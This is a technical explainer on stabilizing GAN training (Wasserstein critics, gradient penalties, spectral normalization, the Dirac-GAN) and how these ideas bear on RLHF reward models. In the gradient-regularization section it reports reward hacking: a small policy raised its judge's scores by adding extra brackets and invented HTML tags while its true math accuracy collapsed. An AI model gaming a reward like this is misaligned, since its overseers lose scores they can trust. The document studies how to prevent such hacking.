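The function $f$ is the critic, and $\|f\|_L$ is its Lipschitz constant, the largest value of $|f(x) - f(x')|/\|x - x'\|$ over all pairs of inputs. In the two-point example, a critic with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can score the data at most $|t|$ higher than the generator's output. For positive $t$, the critic $f(x) = -x$ reaches this maximum. Its slope is −1 everywhere, so training the generator against it moves $t$ toward 0 from any starting distance. Without the limit on the Lipschitz constant, the gap between the two scores could be arbitrarily large.

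Like a reward model's score, this critic's score has no natural zero and no upper limit. Training the critic for longer now helps the generator, because a better estimate of the Wasserstein distance gives a more reliable gradient.

### Weight clipping

Arjovsky and colleagues imposed the limit by clipping every critic weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update. Clipping the weights bounds the critic's slope, though the exact bound depends on the network's architecture. They updated the critic five times for each generator update.

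On 64 by 64 pictures of bedrooms, the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) successfully trained two generator architectures on which an ordinary GAN did badly: a convolutional network without batch normalization, a common stabilizing layer, and a plain four-layer network. The critic's loss also fell as the images improved, whereas the corresponding estimate in an ordinary GAN usually stayed constant or rose.

Arjovsky and colleagues nonetheless called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". A loose limit on the weights makes the critic slow to train, and a tight one can make gradients vanish inside the critic. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) showed this with 12-layer critics, whose gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer depending on the clipping limit. Halving a gradient at each of 12 layers leaves about 1/4,000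 of it. Clipping also pushed the weights toward the two ends of the allowed range and produced critics that missed much of the data's structure.

### The gradient penalty

Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with a cost on the slope itself. Their method, WGAN-GP, trains the critic to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim p_g}[f(\tilde{x})] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\left[\left(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} f(\hat{x})\| - 1\right)^2\right]$$

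with $\lambda = 10$ in all their experiments. A gradient of length 3 at some point costs $10 \times (3-1)^2 = 40$ there, and one of length 1 costs nothing. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of real images $x$ and generate a batch of images $\tilde{x}$.
2. For each pair, pick a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 and blend the images into $\hat{x} = \epsilon x + (1-\epsilon)\tilde{x}$.
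3. Compute the loss, with the penalty at the blended images, and update the critic.
4. After five critic updates, generate a new batch and update the generator to raise the critic's score.

The penalty pulls the gradient's length toward 1 because the best critic has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere on the lines joining matched real and generated points, as in the two-point example. Penalizing only slopes above 1 did slightly worse in the group's tests, but the difference was not statistically significant. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) found the one-sided version more stable and less sensitive to $\lambda$. (Later penalties that pull the gradient toward 0 have better convergence guarantees.)

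To test reliability, Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 random architectures and trained each on 32-by-32-pixel ImageNet images, once as an ordinary GAN and once with WGAN-GP. With an Inception Score of 5 as the threshold for success, 147 architectures succeeded only with WGAN-GP, none succeeded only as an ordinary GAN, 42 succeeded with both methods, and 11 succeeded with neither.

"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" also describes a GAN trained to write text, 32 characters at a time. For each position the generator output a probability for every possible character, and the critic read these probabilities directly, so its gradient could reach the generator. Real text has a single 1 and the rest 0s at each position, so an ordinary discriminator could reject any output that wasn't all 1s and 0s and give the generator no useful gradient. WGAN-GP learned some of the statistics of English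 but misspelled many words, with samples such as "Busino game camperate spent odea".

However, *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) points out that the penalty acts only at the sampled blends and leaves much of the space unchecked. *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reported that standard methods failed to enforce the Lipschitz constraint in its experiments. This is less of a problem in a GAN because the blends shift with the generator's output during training. If developers trained a reward model with the same penalty and then froze it, the policy could move to regions where the penalty had never applied.

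### Spectral normalization

Spectral normalization limits the slope everywhere, including far from any sample. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, divided each of the discriminator's weight matrices $W$ by its largest singular value $\sigma(W)$, the most by which the matrix can stretch any input. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, don't stretch distances at all. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is therefore at most the product of the layers' values:

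$$\|f\|_L \le \sigma(W_1)\,\sigma(W_2)\cdots\sigma(W_n)$$

If three layers can each stretch an input by a factor of 2, the bound is $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$. Dividing each layer's weight matrix by 2 lowers the bound to 1.

The true constant can be well below the bound, because one layer may shrink the direction that another stretches. Suppose the first layer doubles one coordinate and halves the other, and the second layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1 while the bound is 4. Normalizing both layers lowers the true constant to 0.25, which is stricter than intended.

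Computing singular values exactly at every step would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues used power iteration. It starts from a random vector $u$ and repeats

$$v \leftarrow \frac{W^{\top}u}{\|W^{\top}u\|}, \qquad u \leftarrow \frac{Wv}{\|Wv\|}, \qquad \sigma(W) \approx u^{\top} W v$$

Each round turns the vectors further toward the direction that $W$ stretches most. If $W$ doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged, and the starting vector points halfway between the two axes, the estimate is 1.84 after one round and 1.99 after two, while the true value is 2. Weights change little between training steps, so one round per step is enough if it starts from the previous step's $u$.

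Miyato and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using the same standard convolutional architecture for each:

| Method | Inception Score (higher is better) | Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN with weight clipping | 6.41 | 42.6 |
| WGAN-GP | 6.68 | 40.2 |
| Ordinary GAN loss with gradient penalty | 6.93 | 37.7 |
| Ordinary GAN loss with spectral normalization | 7.42 | 29.3 |

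The two best results in the table came from models trained with the ordinary GAN loss, so much of the benefit seems to come from the slope limit rather than the Wasserstein distance. Spectral normalization's advantage was smaller on STL-10, a more varied dataset, where WGAN-GP had a slightly higher Inception Score (8.42 to 8.28) but a slightly worse Fréchet distance (55.1 to 53.1). Spectral normalization also worked at high learning rates at which WGAN-GP failed.

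On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, GANs without normalization collapsed at the start of training. With spectral normalization, a single generator and discriminator produced decent images, which Miyato and colleagues believed was a first. The method became common in large GANs, though BigGAN's developers found that constraining the discriminator enough to keep training stable reduced image quality. Spectral normalization is still in use; *Physics-informed, Generative Adversarial Design of Funicular Shells* (2026) applies it in a GAN that designs curved structural shells.

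Miyato and colleagues also found that with weight clipping, most layers passed on only a few directions of variation, so the discriminator scored images using only a few features. Spectral normalization kept more directions in use because it restricts only the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix. A reward model that relies on a few features would presumably be easier to exploit, so how developers limit the slope could matter as much as the limit they choose.

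### Flat rewards in reinforcement learning

The vanishing gradient problem doesn't carry over to RLHF in its original form, because the policy never receives the reward model's gradient with respect to the text. There is a counterpart, though. Suppose a policy gives answer 1 with probability $p = \sigma(s)$ and answer 2 otherwise, where $s$ is a number that training can adjust and $\sigma$ is again the squashing function from the Bradley-Terry model. If the rewards are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the derivative of the average reward with respect to $s$ is

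$$p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2)$$

If the two rewards are nearly equal, the policy learns almost nothing, even when the reward model ranks the answers correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a general version of this result by bounding the policy's gradient in terms of the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers.

A perfect discriminator would therefore make a poor reward too, because it would give everything the policy writes a score of 0. Rescaling the rewards to a fixed spread would restore the size of the updates but amplify noise along with any real differences, much as the $\log D$ loss does.

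### What a slope limit could do for a reward model

If a reward model's Lipschitz constant is at most $K$, an answer at distance $d$ from a good answer can score at most $Kd$ higher, so the reward can't have sharp, isolated peaks. With $K = 1$, a policy's answer must be at least 5 units away from every good answer to beat them all by 5 points.

Limiting the slope does not make the highest-scoring answer good. In the earlier toy case, the reward $2x$ put the center of the best policy at $x = 21$. Halving the reward lowers its slope from 2 to 1 and moves the center to $x = 11$, which is still ten standard deviations beyond typical values. Doubling $\beta$ would have the same effect, because shrinking all rewards by the same factor is equivalent to strengthening the KL penalty. A slope limit therefore adds something only if it changes the shape of the reward, flattening sudden jumps while keeping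 the broad differences between good and bad answers.

A reward model for text should sometimes give very different scores to similar inputs. A tiny change to a photograph almost never changes what it shows, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. If people would prefer one of two answers 99% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model requires a reward gap of about 4.6 points. A reward model with a slope limit of 1 could produce that gap only if the answers were at least 4.6 units apart.

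The guarantee then depends on how distance is measured. In Gulrajani and colleagues' text experiment, replacing one character with another moves a text by $\sqrt{2}$, so "now" is as close to "not" as it is to "nox". Distance in a language model's internal representations would reflect meaning better, but the guarantee would then depend on that learned representation, and a policy could learn to make small changes in wording that change the representation a lot.

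Little published work seems to limit the slope of a language reward model directly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) sorts most existing defenses against reward hacking into more robust reward models, such as ensembles, and restrictions on the policy's updates, such as the KL penalty. The closest method to a slope limit may be the one in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), which penalizes squared differences between the reward model's scores at neighboring tokens of one answer. This reduces noise in the scores over the course of an answer, but it doesn't limit how much the scores of two similar answers can differ.

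Limiting the reward's range is easier and has more evidence behind it. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that lower ceilings on the reward substantially reduced hacking. It reports a similar effect from raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, which lowered the learned score but improved the win rate. It recommends rewards that grow quickly at first and then level off.

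In a GAN, limiting the range of the critic's scores can't replace limiting their slope. If the scores only have to stay between −1 and 1, the best critic in the two-point example gives the data 1 and the generator's output −1 for every nonzero $t$, so the flat regions return. RLHF can use a ceiling because training compares the scores of sampled answers and doesn't need a slope between them. The ceiling removes the incentive to push a score ever higher.

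### Penalizing the policy's gradient instead

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model alone and change how the policy trains. Their objective is

$$\max_\phi \; J(\phi) - \gamma\, \|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights, $J$ is its average reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. WGAN-GP penalizes the gradient of the critic's score with respect to the critic's input, and so reshapes the critic. Gradient regularization penalizes the gradient of the average reward with respect to the policy's weights, so it steers the policy toward flat regions of a reward that stays as it is.

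The argument for penalizing the gradient has three steps. First, the penalty favors flat maxima, where small changes to the policy's weights reduce the reward only slightly. Second, for a policy with continuous actions and a smooth reward, a flat maximum in the weights implies that the reward also changes gradually around the policy's outputs. Third, if the true reward changes gradually, any large jump in the learned reward between similar outputs must be an error.

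Ackermann and colleagues quantify the last step. Suppose the true rewards of two similar outputs can differ by at most 0.1, so the better one is preferred at most 52% of the time, but their learned rewards differ by more than 2, which implies a preference rate above 88%. If 10% of the policy's output pairs are like this, the reward model's loss on the policy's outputs exceeds the best possible loss by at least $2 \times (0.88 - 0.52)^2 \times 0.1$, or about 0.025.

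They first looked for the link between flatness and accuracy in a summarization task, using a larger reward model as the gold reward. In a run with a 1-billion-parameter model, the gradient's size, the sharpness of the maximum and the trained reward model's loss on the policy's current outputs fell together. This run used reference resets, which periodically replace the starting model in the KL penalty with the current policy. Resets raised that model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed strength of the ordinary KL penalty did as well. Resets also gave large gains for two other models, but a fourth had a win rate of 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without.

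The explicit penalty was then tested against a tuned KL penalty on two kinds of task. In the first, Qwen 2.5 models learned to follow instructions from a trained reward model. In the second, they learned grade-school math from the scores of a small language model acting as judge:

| Task and policy size | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion (win rate) | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
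| Instructions, 1.5 billion (win rate) | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion (win rate) | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Math with a judge, 0.5 billion (accuracy) | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Math with a judge, 1.5 billion (accuracy) | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The clearest hacking occurred in the math experiments. Without regularization, the 0.5-billion-parameter model got high scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and its gradient grew as its true accuracy collapsed. The penalty added little training time, because generating answers takes far longer than updating the policy. In a separate math experiment, the penalty increased the average update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

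These are good results for a simple change, but the models were small, and the theory doesn't strictly apply to language models, which choose discrete tokens. In the two-answer formula, the derivative $p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2)$ also approaches zero as $p$ approaches 1, so a policy that almost always gives the same answer has a tiny gradient whether that answer is good or an exploit. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that a reward model may have maxima that are flat but wrong. They warn that in such a case the penalty could cause reward hacking and a small gradient would wrongly suggest safety, though they didn't observe one.

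## The Dirac-GAN: a two-parameter model of training with a moving and a frozen critic

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) introduced the Dirac-GAN, a GAN with only two parameters, in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* and used it to compare methods for stabilizing GANs. Even this small model can show how training can go in circles when the critic keeps learning, and how the generator can run past its target when the critic stops learning.

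As in the earlier two-point example, the real data always equal 0 and the generator always outputs one number, here called $\theta$. The critic computes $\psi x$ for an input $x$, so $\psi$ is its slope. The loss is

$$L(\theta, \psi) = f(\psi\theta) + f(0), \qquad f(t) = -\log(1 + e^{-t})$$

The generator changes $\theta$ to lower the loss, and the critic changes $\psi$ to raise it. With these signs, the critic's output is high for generated data, so the generator's score, as used so far, is $-\psi x$. At $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 1$, the data score 0 and the generator's output scores −1, so the generator can raise its score by moving left, toward the data.

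### Why training goes in circles

The derivative of $f$ is $f'(t) = 1/(1 + e^t)$, which is always positive and equals 1/2 at $t = 0$. If both players take a gradient step at the same time with learning rate $h$, the updates are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - h f'(\theta\psi)\,\psi, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi + h f'(\theta\psi)\,\theta$$

Both updates are zero only at $\theta = \psi = 0$, where the generator matches the data and the critic is flat. To see whether training gets there, let the steps become very small, so that $\theta$ and $\psi$ move continuously. Then

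$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\theta^2 + \psi^2\right) = 2\theta\left(-f'\psi\right) + 2\psi\left(f'\theta\right) = 0$$

The pair $(\theta, \psi)$ therefore travels around a circle and never gets closer to the center. Suppose it starts at $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 0$. The critic's slope grows while the generator is to the right of the data. When the generator reaches 0, the slope is at its maximum of 1, so the generator overshoots. The slope then falls, but it doesn't become negative and push the generator back until the generator has reached −1.

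The same result follows from the matrix of derivatives of the two velocities at the center:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -f'(0) \\ f'(0) & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Small deviations shrink if the eigenvalues of this matrix have negative real parts, and rotate if they have nonzero imaginary parts. Here the eigenvalues are $\pm i f'(0) = \pm 0.5i$, so small deviations rotate without shrinking.

When both players update simultaneously in steps of finite size, the pair $(\theta, \psi)$ spirals outward at any learning rate, because each update multiplies $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ by $1 + h^2 f'(\theta\psi)^2$. With $h = 0.1$ and a start close to the center, the pair is about 3.5 times as far from the center after 1,000 steps. When the players took turns updating, as they usually do in GAN training, Mescheder and colleagues found stable cycles and no sign of convergence.

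In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues recommended training the generator to maximize $\log D$. With this loss, the Dirac-GAN does converge in continuous time, but very slowly, with the distance from the center falling roughly as $\sqrt{8/t}$. Getting within 0.1 takes about 800 units of time, or 64 trips around the center, and getting within 0.01 takes a hundred times as long.

The thin sheet that real images probably occupy can cause the same problem. Even if the generator matches the data exactly, the GAN objective doesn't make the critic flat in directions that lead off the sheet, and any slope left in those directions pushes the generator away from the data. Earlier work had proved that GAN training converges if it starts near the solution and the distributions aren't confined to thin sheets. The Dirac-GAN shows that the proof needs the second condition.

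### Pulling the critic's slope toward zero

Mescheder and colleagues proposed charging the critic for any slope at all. Their R1 penalty applies the charge at real data, and their R2 penalty applies it at generated data:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2$$

In the Dirac-GAN the slope is $\psi$ everywhere, so both penalties equal $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$. This adds $-\gamma\psi$ to the critic's velocity, and the matrix at the center becomes

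$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -f'(0) \\ f'(0) & -\gamma \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues solve $\lambda(\lambda + \gamma) + f'(0)^2 = 0$, which gives

$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - f'(0)^2}$$

For any positive $\gamma$, the real parts are negative, so small deviations die out. At $\gamma = 0.2$, the eigenvalues are about $-0.1 \pm 0.49i$. The two parameters still circle the equilibrium, but each circuit reduces their distance from it to about 28% of what it was. At $\gamma = 1$, both eigenvalues are −0.5 and the rotation disappears. A penalty stronger than this slows training. At $\gamma = 5$, one eigenvalue is about −0.05, because the critic is so flat that the generator barely moves.

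Adding random noise to the real and generated data damps the rotation in a similar way. In 2017, Roth and colleagues derived a penalty that approximates the effect of this noise, and R1 and R2 are simplified versions of that penalty.

Mescheder and colleagues proved that R1 or R2 alone also makes training converge for full-sized networks, provided that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and the critic can detect any departure from them. Training must also start close enough to the solution, with small enough learning rates. The error then shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, even when the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface. In their image experiments, which included all 1,000 ImageNet classes and faces at 1024 by 1024 pixels, GANs without a penalty soon produced little variety, while R1 kept training stable.

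WGAN-GP, by contrast, pulls the gradient's length toward 1, which is wrong once the generator has reached the data and the critic should be flat. In the Dirac-GAN, its penalty is $\frac{\gamma}{2}(|\psi| - 1)^2$, which is zero at $\psi = \pm 1$ and pushes the slope away from $\psi = 0$ when it is nearby. With $\gamma = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, each step near the center changes $\psi$ by about 0.1, however close the pair is to the center, so the pair can't settle there.

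Mescheder and colleagues proved this for a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of critic updates per generator update. They added that training might converge if the critic were kept exactly optimal, and that WGAN-GP has worked well in practice despite the result.

### What local convergence leaves open

A guarantee for training that starts "close enough to the solution" may not apply at the beginning of training, when the generator is far from the data. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a test with 1,000 kinds of images, training failed early with R1 alone but was stable with both R1 and R2. When training failed, the critic's gradient exploded on generated images, where R1 doesn't apply.

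Even together, the two penalties don't constrain the critic's slope between samples. Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, pointed out that a critic can be flat at every real and generated sample and very steep in between. If it scores a real image 0.2 higher than a generated one and the two are 0.001 apart, its average slope between them must be at least 200. They proposed a penalty that also pulls the slope toward zero, but along paths from generated to real samples. The Dirac-GAN can't show this weakness, because its critic has the same slope everywhere.

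### R1 and R2 in video generation

Developers now use these penalties on much larger networks. Adversarial training can turn a diffusion model, which needs many denoising steps to make a video, into a generator that needs only one. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025), Lin, Xia and colleagues did this with a generator and a discriminator of 8 billion parameters each, and produced two-second videos at 1280 by 720 pixels.

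Updating a discriminator with R1 means differentiating a gradient a second time, which standard software for training large transformers did not support. The paper's substitute compares the discriminator's output on a real video $x$ with its output after adding a little noise $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(D(x) - D(x + \delta)\big)^2\right] \approx s^2\,\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each value. The approximation holds because a small change $\delta$ in the input changes the output by about $\delta \cdot \nabla_x D$. The approximation is exact for the Dirac-GAN's linear critic, where the penalty is $s^2\psi^2$. Without this term, the discriminator's loss in the video experiments quickly approached zero, and the generator produced only what the paper calls "colored plates".

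Later video models use several versions of the penalties:

| Model | Penalty | Denoising steps |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training (2025) | Approximate R1 and R2 | 1 |
| AAD-1 (2026) | Approximate R1 and R2 | 1 |
| VDOT++ (2026) | Approximate R1 | A few |
| AgentGarten (2026) | Exact R1 and R2 | 4 |

In *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated videos up to a minute long at 24 frames per second. They combined the penalties with the loss that Huang and colleagues used, which scores a generated sample relative to a real one. This is the same loss used to train a Bradley-Terry reward model, with the real sample as the preferred answer.

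Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *AAD-1*, varied the weight of the penalties on a 14-billion-parameter model. Training soon collapsed at a weight of 0, and the frames had visible grid patterns at 50. They chose 20. Their noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, so a weight of 20 corresponds to $20 \times 0.05^2 = 0.05$ on the squared gradient.

*VDOT++* (2026) applies the approximation only to real videos. *AgentGarten* (2026) avoids the approximation by freezing most of the discriminator and training only a small head at the end. The frozen part's derivatives then don't depend on the weights being trained, so the exact penalty requires differentiating only the head a second time.

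These projects also start the adversarial stage from a pretrained generator, which fits the theory's requirement that training start near the solution. When Li and colleagues skipped the earlier stage that brings their one-step generator closer to the original diffusion model, the results degraded severely. But the adversarial runs are short. Li and colleagues trained the generator for 200 steps, and the 2025 project on two-second videos kept the version of its image model saved after 350 updates, before quality started to fall. The experiments are good evidence that the penalties prevent an early collapse, but they don't test whether training would eventually converge.

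### Freezing the critic

The Dirac-GAN also gives a simple picture of RLHF's frozen reward model. The calculations from here on extend the example and are not in Mescheder and colleagues' paper.

Fix the critic's slope at $\psi = 1$ and start the generator at $\theta = 1$. The generator's velocity is now

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta}}$$

This is negative for every $\theta$, so the generator moves left forever. It reaches the data at time $\int_0^1 (1 + e^\theta)\,d\theta = e$, or about 2.7, passes through at a speed of 0.5, and is at about −6.3 by time 10. Its score, $-\theta$, rises throughout, from −1 to 0 to 6.3, while its distance from the data falls from 1 to 0 and then grows to 6.3. This is overoptimization, and a participant in the argument about generated faces predicted the same drift for a GAN whose discriminator stops learning. If the generator maximizes $\log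 D$ instead, it slows down as it moves away and reaches only about −2.0 by time 10, but it never stops or turns back.

R1 and R2 can't prevent this because they work by changing the critic's weights, and when the critic is frozen, $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ is a constant. One could apply the penalty while training the critic and then freeze it. With the generator held at 1 during that training and $\gamma = 1$, the best slope solves $1/(1 + e^{\psi}) = \psi$, which gives about 0.40. The generator then reaches the data at time 5.6 instead of 2.7, but still moves past it.

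R1 and R2 remove the oscillation that occurs when the critic is also training, but they don't stop the generator from drifting when the critic is frozen. The generator drifts because the frozen critic is out of date. It was trained when the generator was at $\theta = 1$, with the data to its left, but at $\theta = -6.3$ the data are to its right. Retraining the critic on the generator's new position would make the critic's slope negative and send the generator back.

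### Adding a pull toward the starting point

RLHF's usual protection is the KL penalty, which we can represent in this example with the term $\frac{\beta}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$. If the generator produced a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1, this term would be exactly $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the generator's starting distribution.

With the critic frozen at $\psi = 1$, the generator comes to rest where the pull balances the critic's push:

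$$\beta(1 - \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta}}$$

| Strength of pull, $\beta$ | Resting point, $\theta$ | Distance from data | Score, $-\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −2.76 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| 0.1 | −9.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |

The generator ends up on the data only when $\beta = 0.5$. With a larger $\beta$, the stronger pull stops it before it reaches the data. With $\beta$ below about 0.37, it ends up farther from the data than it started, although its score is higher.

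The right strength depends on facts that the developer of a real system wouldn't know. It is $\psi/(2\theta_0)$ for a generator that starts at $\theta_0$, so a start at 2 would require $\beta = 0.25$. To find the right strength, the developer would need an independent measure of how close the generator is to the data, which in RLHF means fresh human judgments or another trusted evaluation.

If the critic keeps learning, the choice matters much less. The critic's slope stops changing only when $\theta = 0$, so any resting point must be on the data. At $\theta = 0$, the pull has strength $\beta$ and the critic's push is $\psi/2$, so they cancel when $\psi = 2\beta$. For $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the eigenvalues at this point have negative real parts, so training that starts nearby converges. At $\beta = 0.1$, where the frozen critic sends the generator to −9, the eigenvalues are about $-0.045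 \pm 0.50i$.

*Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) proves that pulling the generator toward a moving target, a running average of its own past weights, also makes the Dirac-GAN converge when the critic keeps learning. With a frozen critic, the average would follow the generator away from the data, and the pull would only slow the drift. The reference resets that Ackermann and colleagues tested in RLHF also move the anchor. If the toy model is a guide, resets must help for some reason other than holding the policy near its starting point. This is consistent with the researchers' explanation that resets help the policy find flatter regions of the reward.

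The frozen critic in this example is a pessimistic model of a reward model because a straight line has no peak. If the frozen score were $-x^2$, which is highest at the data, the generator would settle at 0 without any pull. A pull toward 1 would only keep it from reaching the data, leaving it at 0.33 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.05 for $\beta = 0.1$. A Dirac-GAN critic can't learn such a peak because it is trained on generated data from only one side of the real data at a time. A reward model can learn one if people have compared answers on both sides of the best one, such as answers that are too short and too long. It is more likely to resemble the straight line for qualities that only seemed to help in the comparisons it was trained on.

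## Discriminator overfitting in BigGAN and StyleGAN2

In the Dirac-GAN, every real example is the same number, so the critic has nothing to memorize. A discriminator for images can have tens of millions of weights, enough to memorize many of its training images. A discriminator that memorizes them is overfitting, which means it gives high scores to those images and low scores to other real photographs.

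BigGAN's discriminator memorized ImageNet, but its generator still produced the best images of its time. When researchers trained StyleGAN2 on only a few thousand faces, its discriminator also memorized them, and the generated faces got worse. Reward models also learn from limited data, so it matters which case they resemble.

### The Inception Score and FID

The experiments measure image quality with an Inception network, a classifier that has already learned to label photographs. The Inception Score is

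$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\left[\text{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\right]\right)$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's set of label probabilities for one generated image and $p(y)$ is the average over all generated images. If the classifier is certain about every image and 1,000 classes appear equally often, the score is 1,000. If it gives every image the same probabilities, the score is 1.

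The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the Inception network's internal features for real and generated images by fitting a Gaussian to each set. For a single feature with means $m_r$ and $m_g$ and standard deviations $s_r$ and $s_g$, the FID is $(m_r - m_g)^2 + (s_r - s_g)^2$, so lower is better. Images that are realistic but too similar make $s_g$ too small and raise the FID. The Inception Score doesn't penalize a lack of variety within a class.

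Both measures depend on a learned network, so they can also be misleading. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018), which introduced BigGAN, reports an Inception Score of 233 for ImageNet's training photographs and only 166 for its validation photographs. The classifier had learned from the training photographs and was more confident about them. Keeping the generator's random inputs close to zero raised a deeper BigGAN's score to 253, above both sets of real photographs, while its FID worsened from 5.7 to 25.

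### BigGAN's memorized training set

BigGAN had two to four times as many parameters as earlier GANs and used batches eight times as large. At 128 by 128 pixels, it raised the best Inception Score on ImageNet from 52.5 to 166.5 and lowered the best FID from 18.65 to 7.4. But training always collapsed eventually, typically after about 165,000 steps for the standard model. Image quality fell from its best to its worst within a few hundred steps, so the researchers used weights saved before the collapse.

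The discriminator's loss approached zero during training, which suggested memorization. To check, Brock and colleagues tested discriminators from before the collapse on real photographs. The discriminators classified over 98% of training images correctly but only 50% to 55% of validation images, which is no better than guessing. This happened with every regularization method they used. An optimal discriminator facing a perfect generator would also have to guess, but it would do so on training images too.

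The generator doesn't seem to have memorized the photographs. Its images looked clearly different from the most similar training images, and it could blend smoothly from one image to another. Brock and colleagues concluded that the discriminator's role is "not explicitly to generalize, but to distill the training data" and give the generator a useful signal.

Their attempts to constrain the discriminator support this view. An R1 penalty of strength 10, the default in Mescheder and colleagues' work, made training stable but cut the Inception Score by 45%, from about 99 to 55. At strength 1, the weakest setting that prevented a sudden collapse, the score fell by 20%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered the score similarly. A smaller discriminator, which has less capacity to memorize, also made training worse.

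The effect of a discriminator penalty depends partly on the amount of training data. *Regularizing Generative Adversarial Networks under Limited Data* (2021) added a penalty on the discriminator's gradient at real images to a BigGAN trained on CIFAR-10. The penalty worsened FID from 9.74 to 10.30 with the full dataset but improved it from 21.86 to 19.10 with a fifth of the data.

More data also helped BigGAN without any new penalty. Training on 292 million images from JFT-300M, a Google dataset, stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps. Widening the networks by a third improved FID from 18.84 to 13.75, although the extra capacity had not helped on ImageNet. Brock and colleagues suggested that larger datasets may partly solve the stability problem.

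### StyleGAN2 with too few faces

Karras, Aittala and colleagues studied the effects of scarce data in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020). They trained StyleGAN2, a successor to the model behind the faces in Grace's argument, on subsets of 70,000 portraits. They also made a set of 140,000 by adding mirror images.

The discriminator's raw output is positive when it rates an image as more likely real than generated. Early in training, the outputs for real and generated faces overlapped, but they then drifted from zero in opposite directions. FID fell (improved) at first but began to rise at about the point when the two groups no longer overlapped enough, and this happened sooner with fewer training images. Meanwhile, the outputs for real faces outside the training set became more like those for generated faces.

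The generator's gradients also became simpler over time. The discriminator responded to only a few features, so the generator could get everything else wrong without lowering its score.

In *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020) found even stronger memorization when they trained BigGAN on 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10. The discriminator's accuracy reached nearly 100% on the training images but fell below 30% on the validation images. It therefore classified most unfamiliar real photographs as generated, and it would probably have given a low score to an equally realistic new picture from the generator too.

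### Altering images without teaching the generator to copy the changes

Image classifiers usually avoid overfitting through augmentation, which means making random changes to the training images, such as shifting them or altering their colors. In a GAN, the result depends on where these changes apply. Zhao and colleagues compared the options on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, using shifts, color changes and blanked-out squares:

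| Images altered | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 9.59 |
| Real images only | 49.38 |
| Real and generated images, but only when training the discriminator | 126.96 |
| Real and generated images, when training either network | 8.59 |

With changes to the real images only, the generator learned to make images with odd colors and missing squares. This is called leaking.

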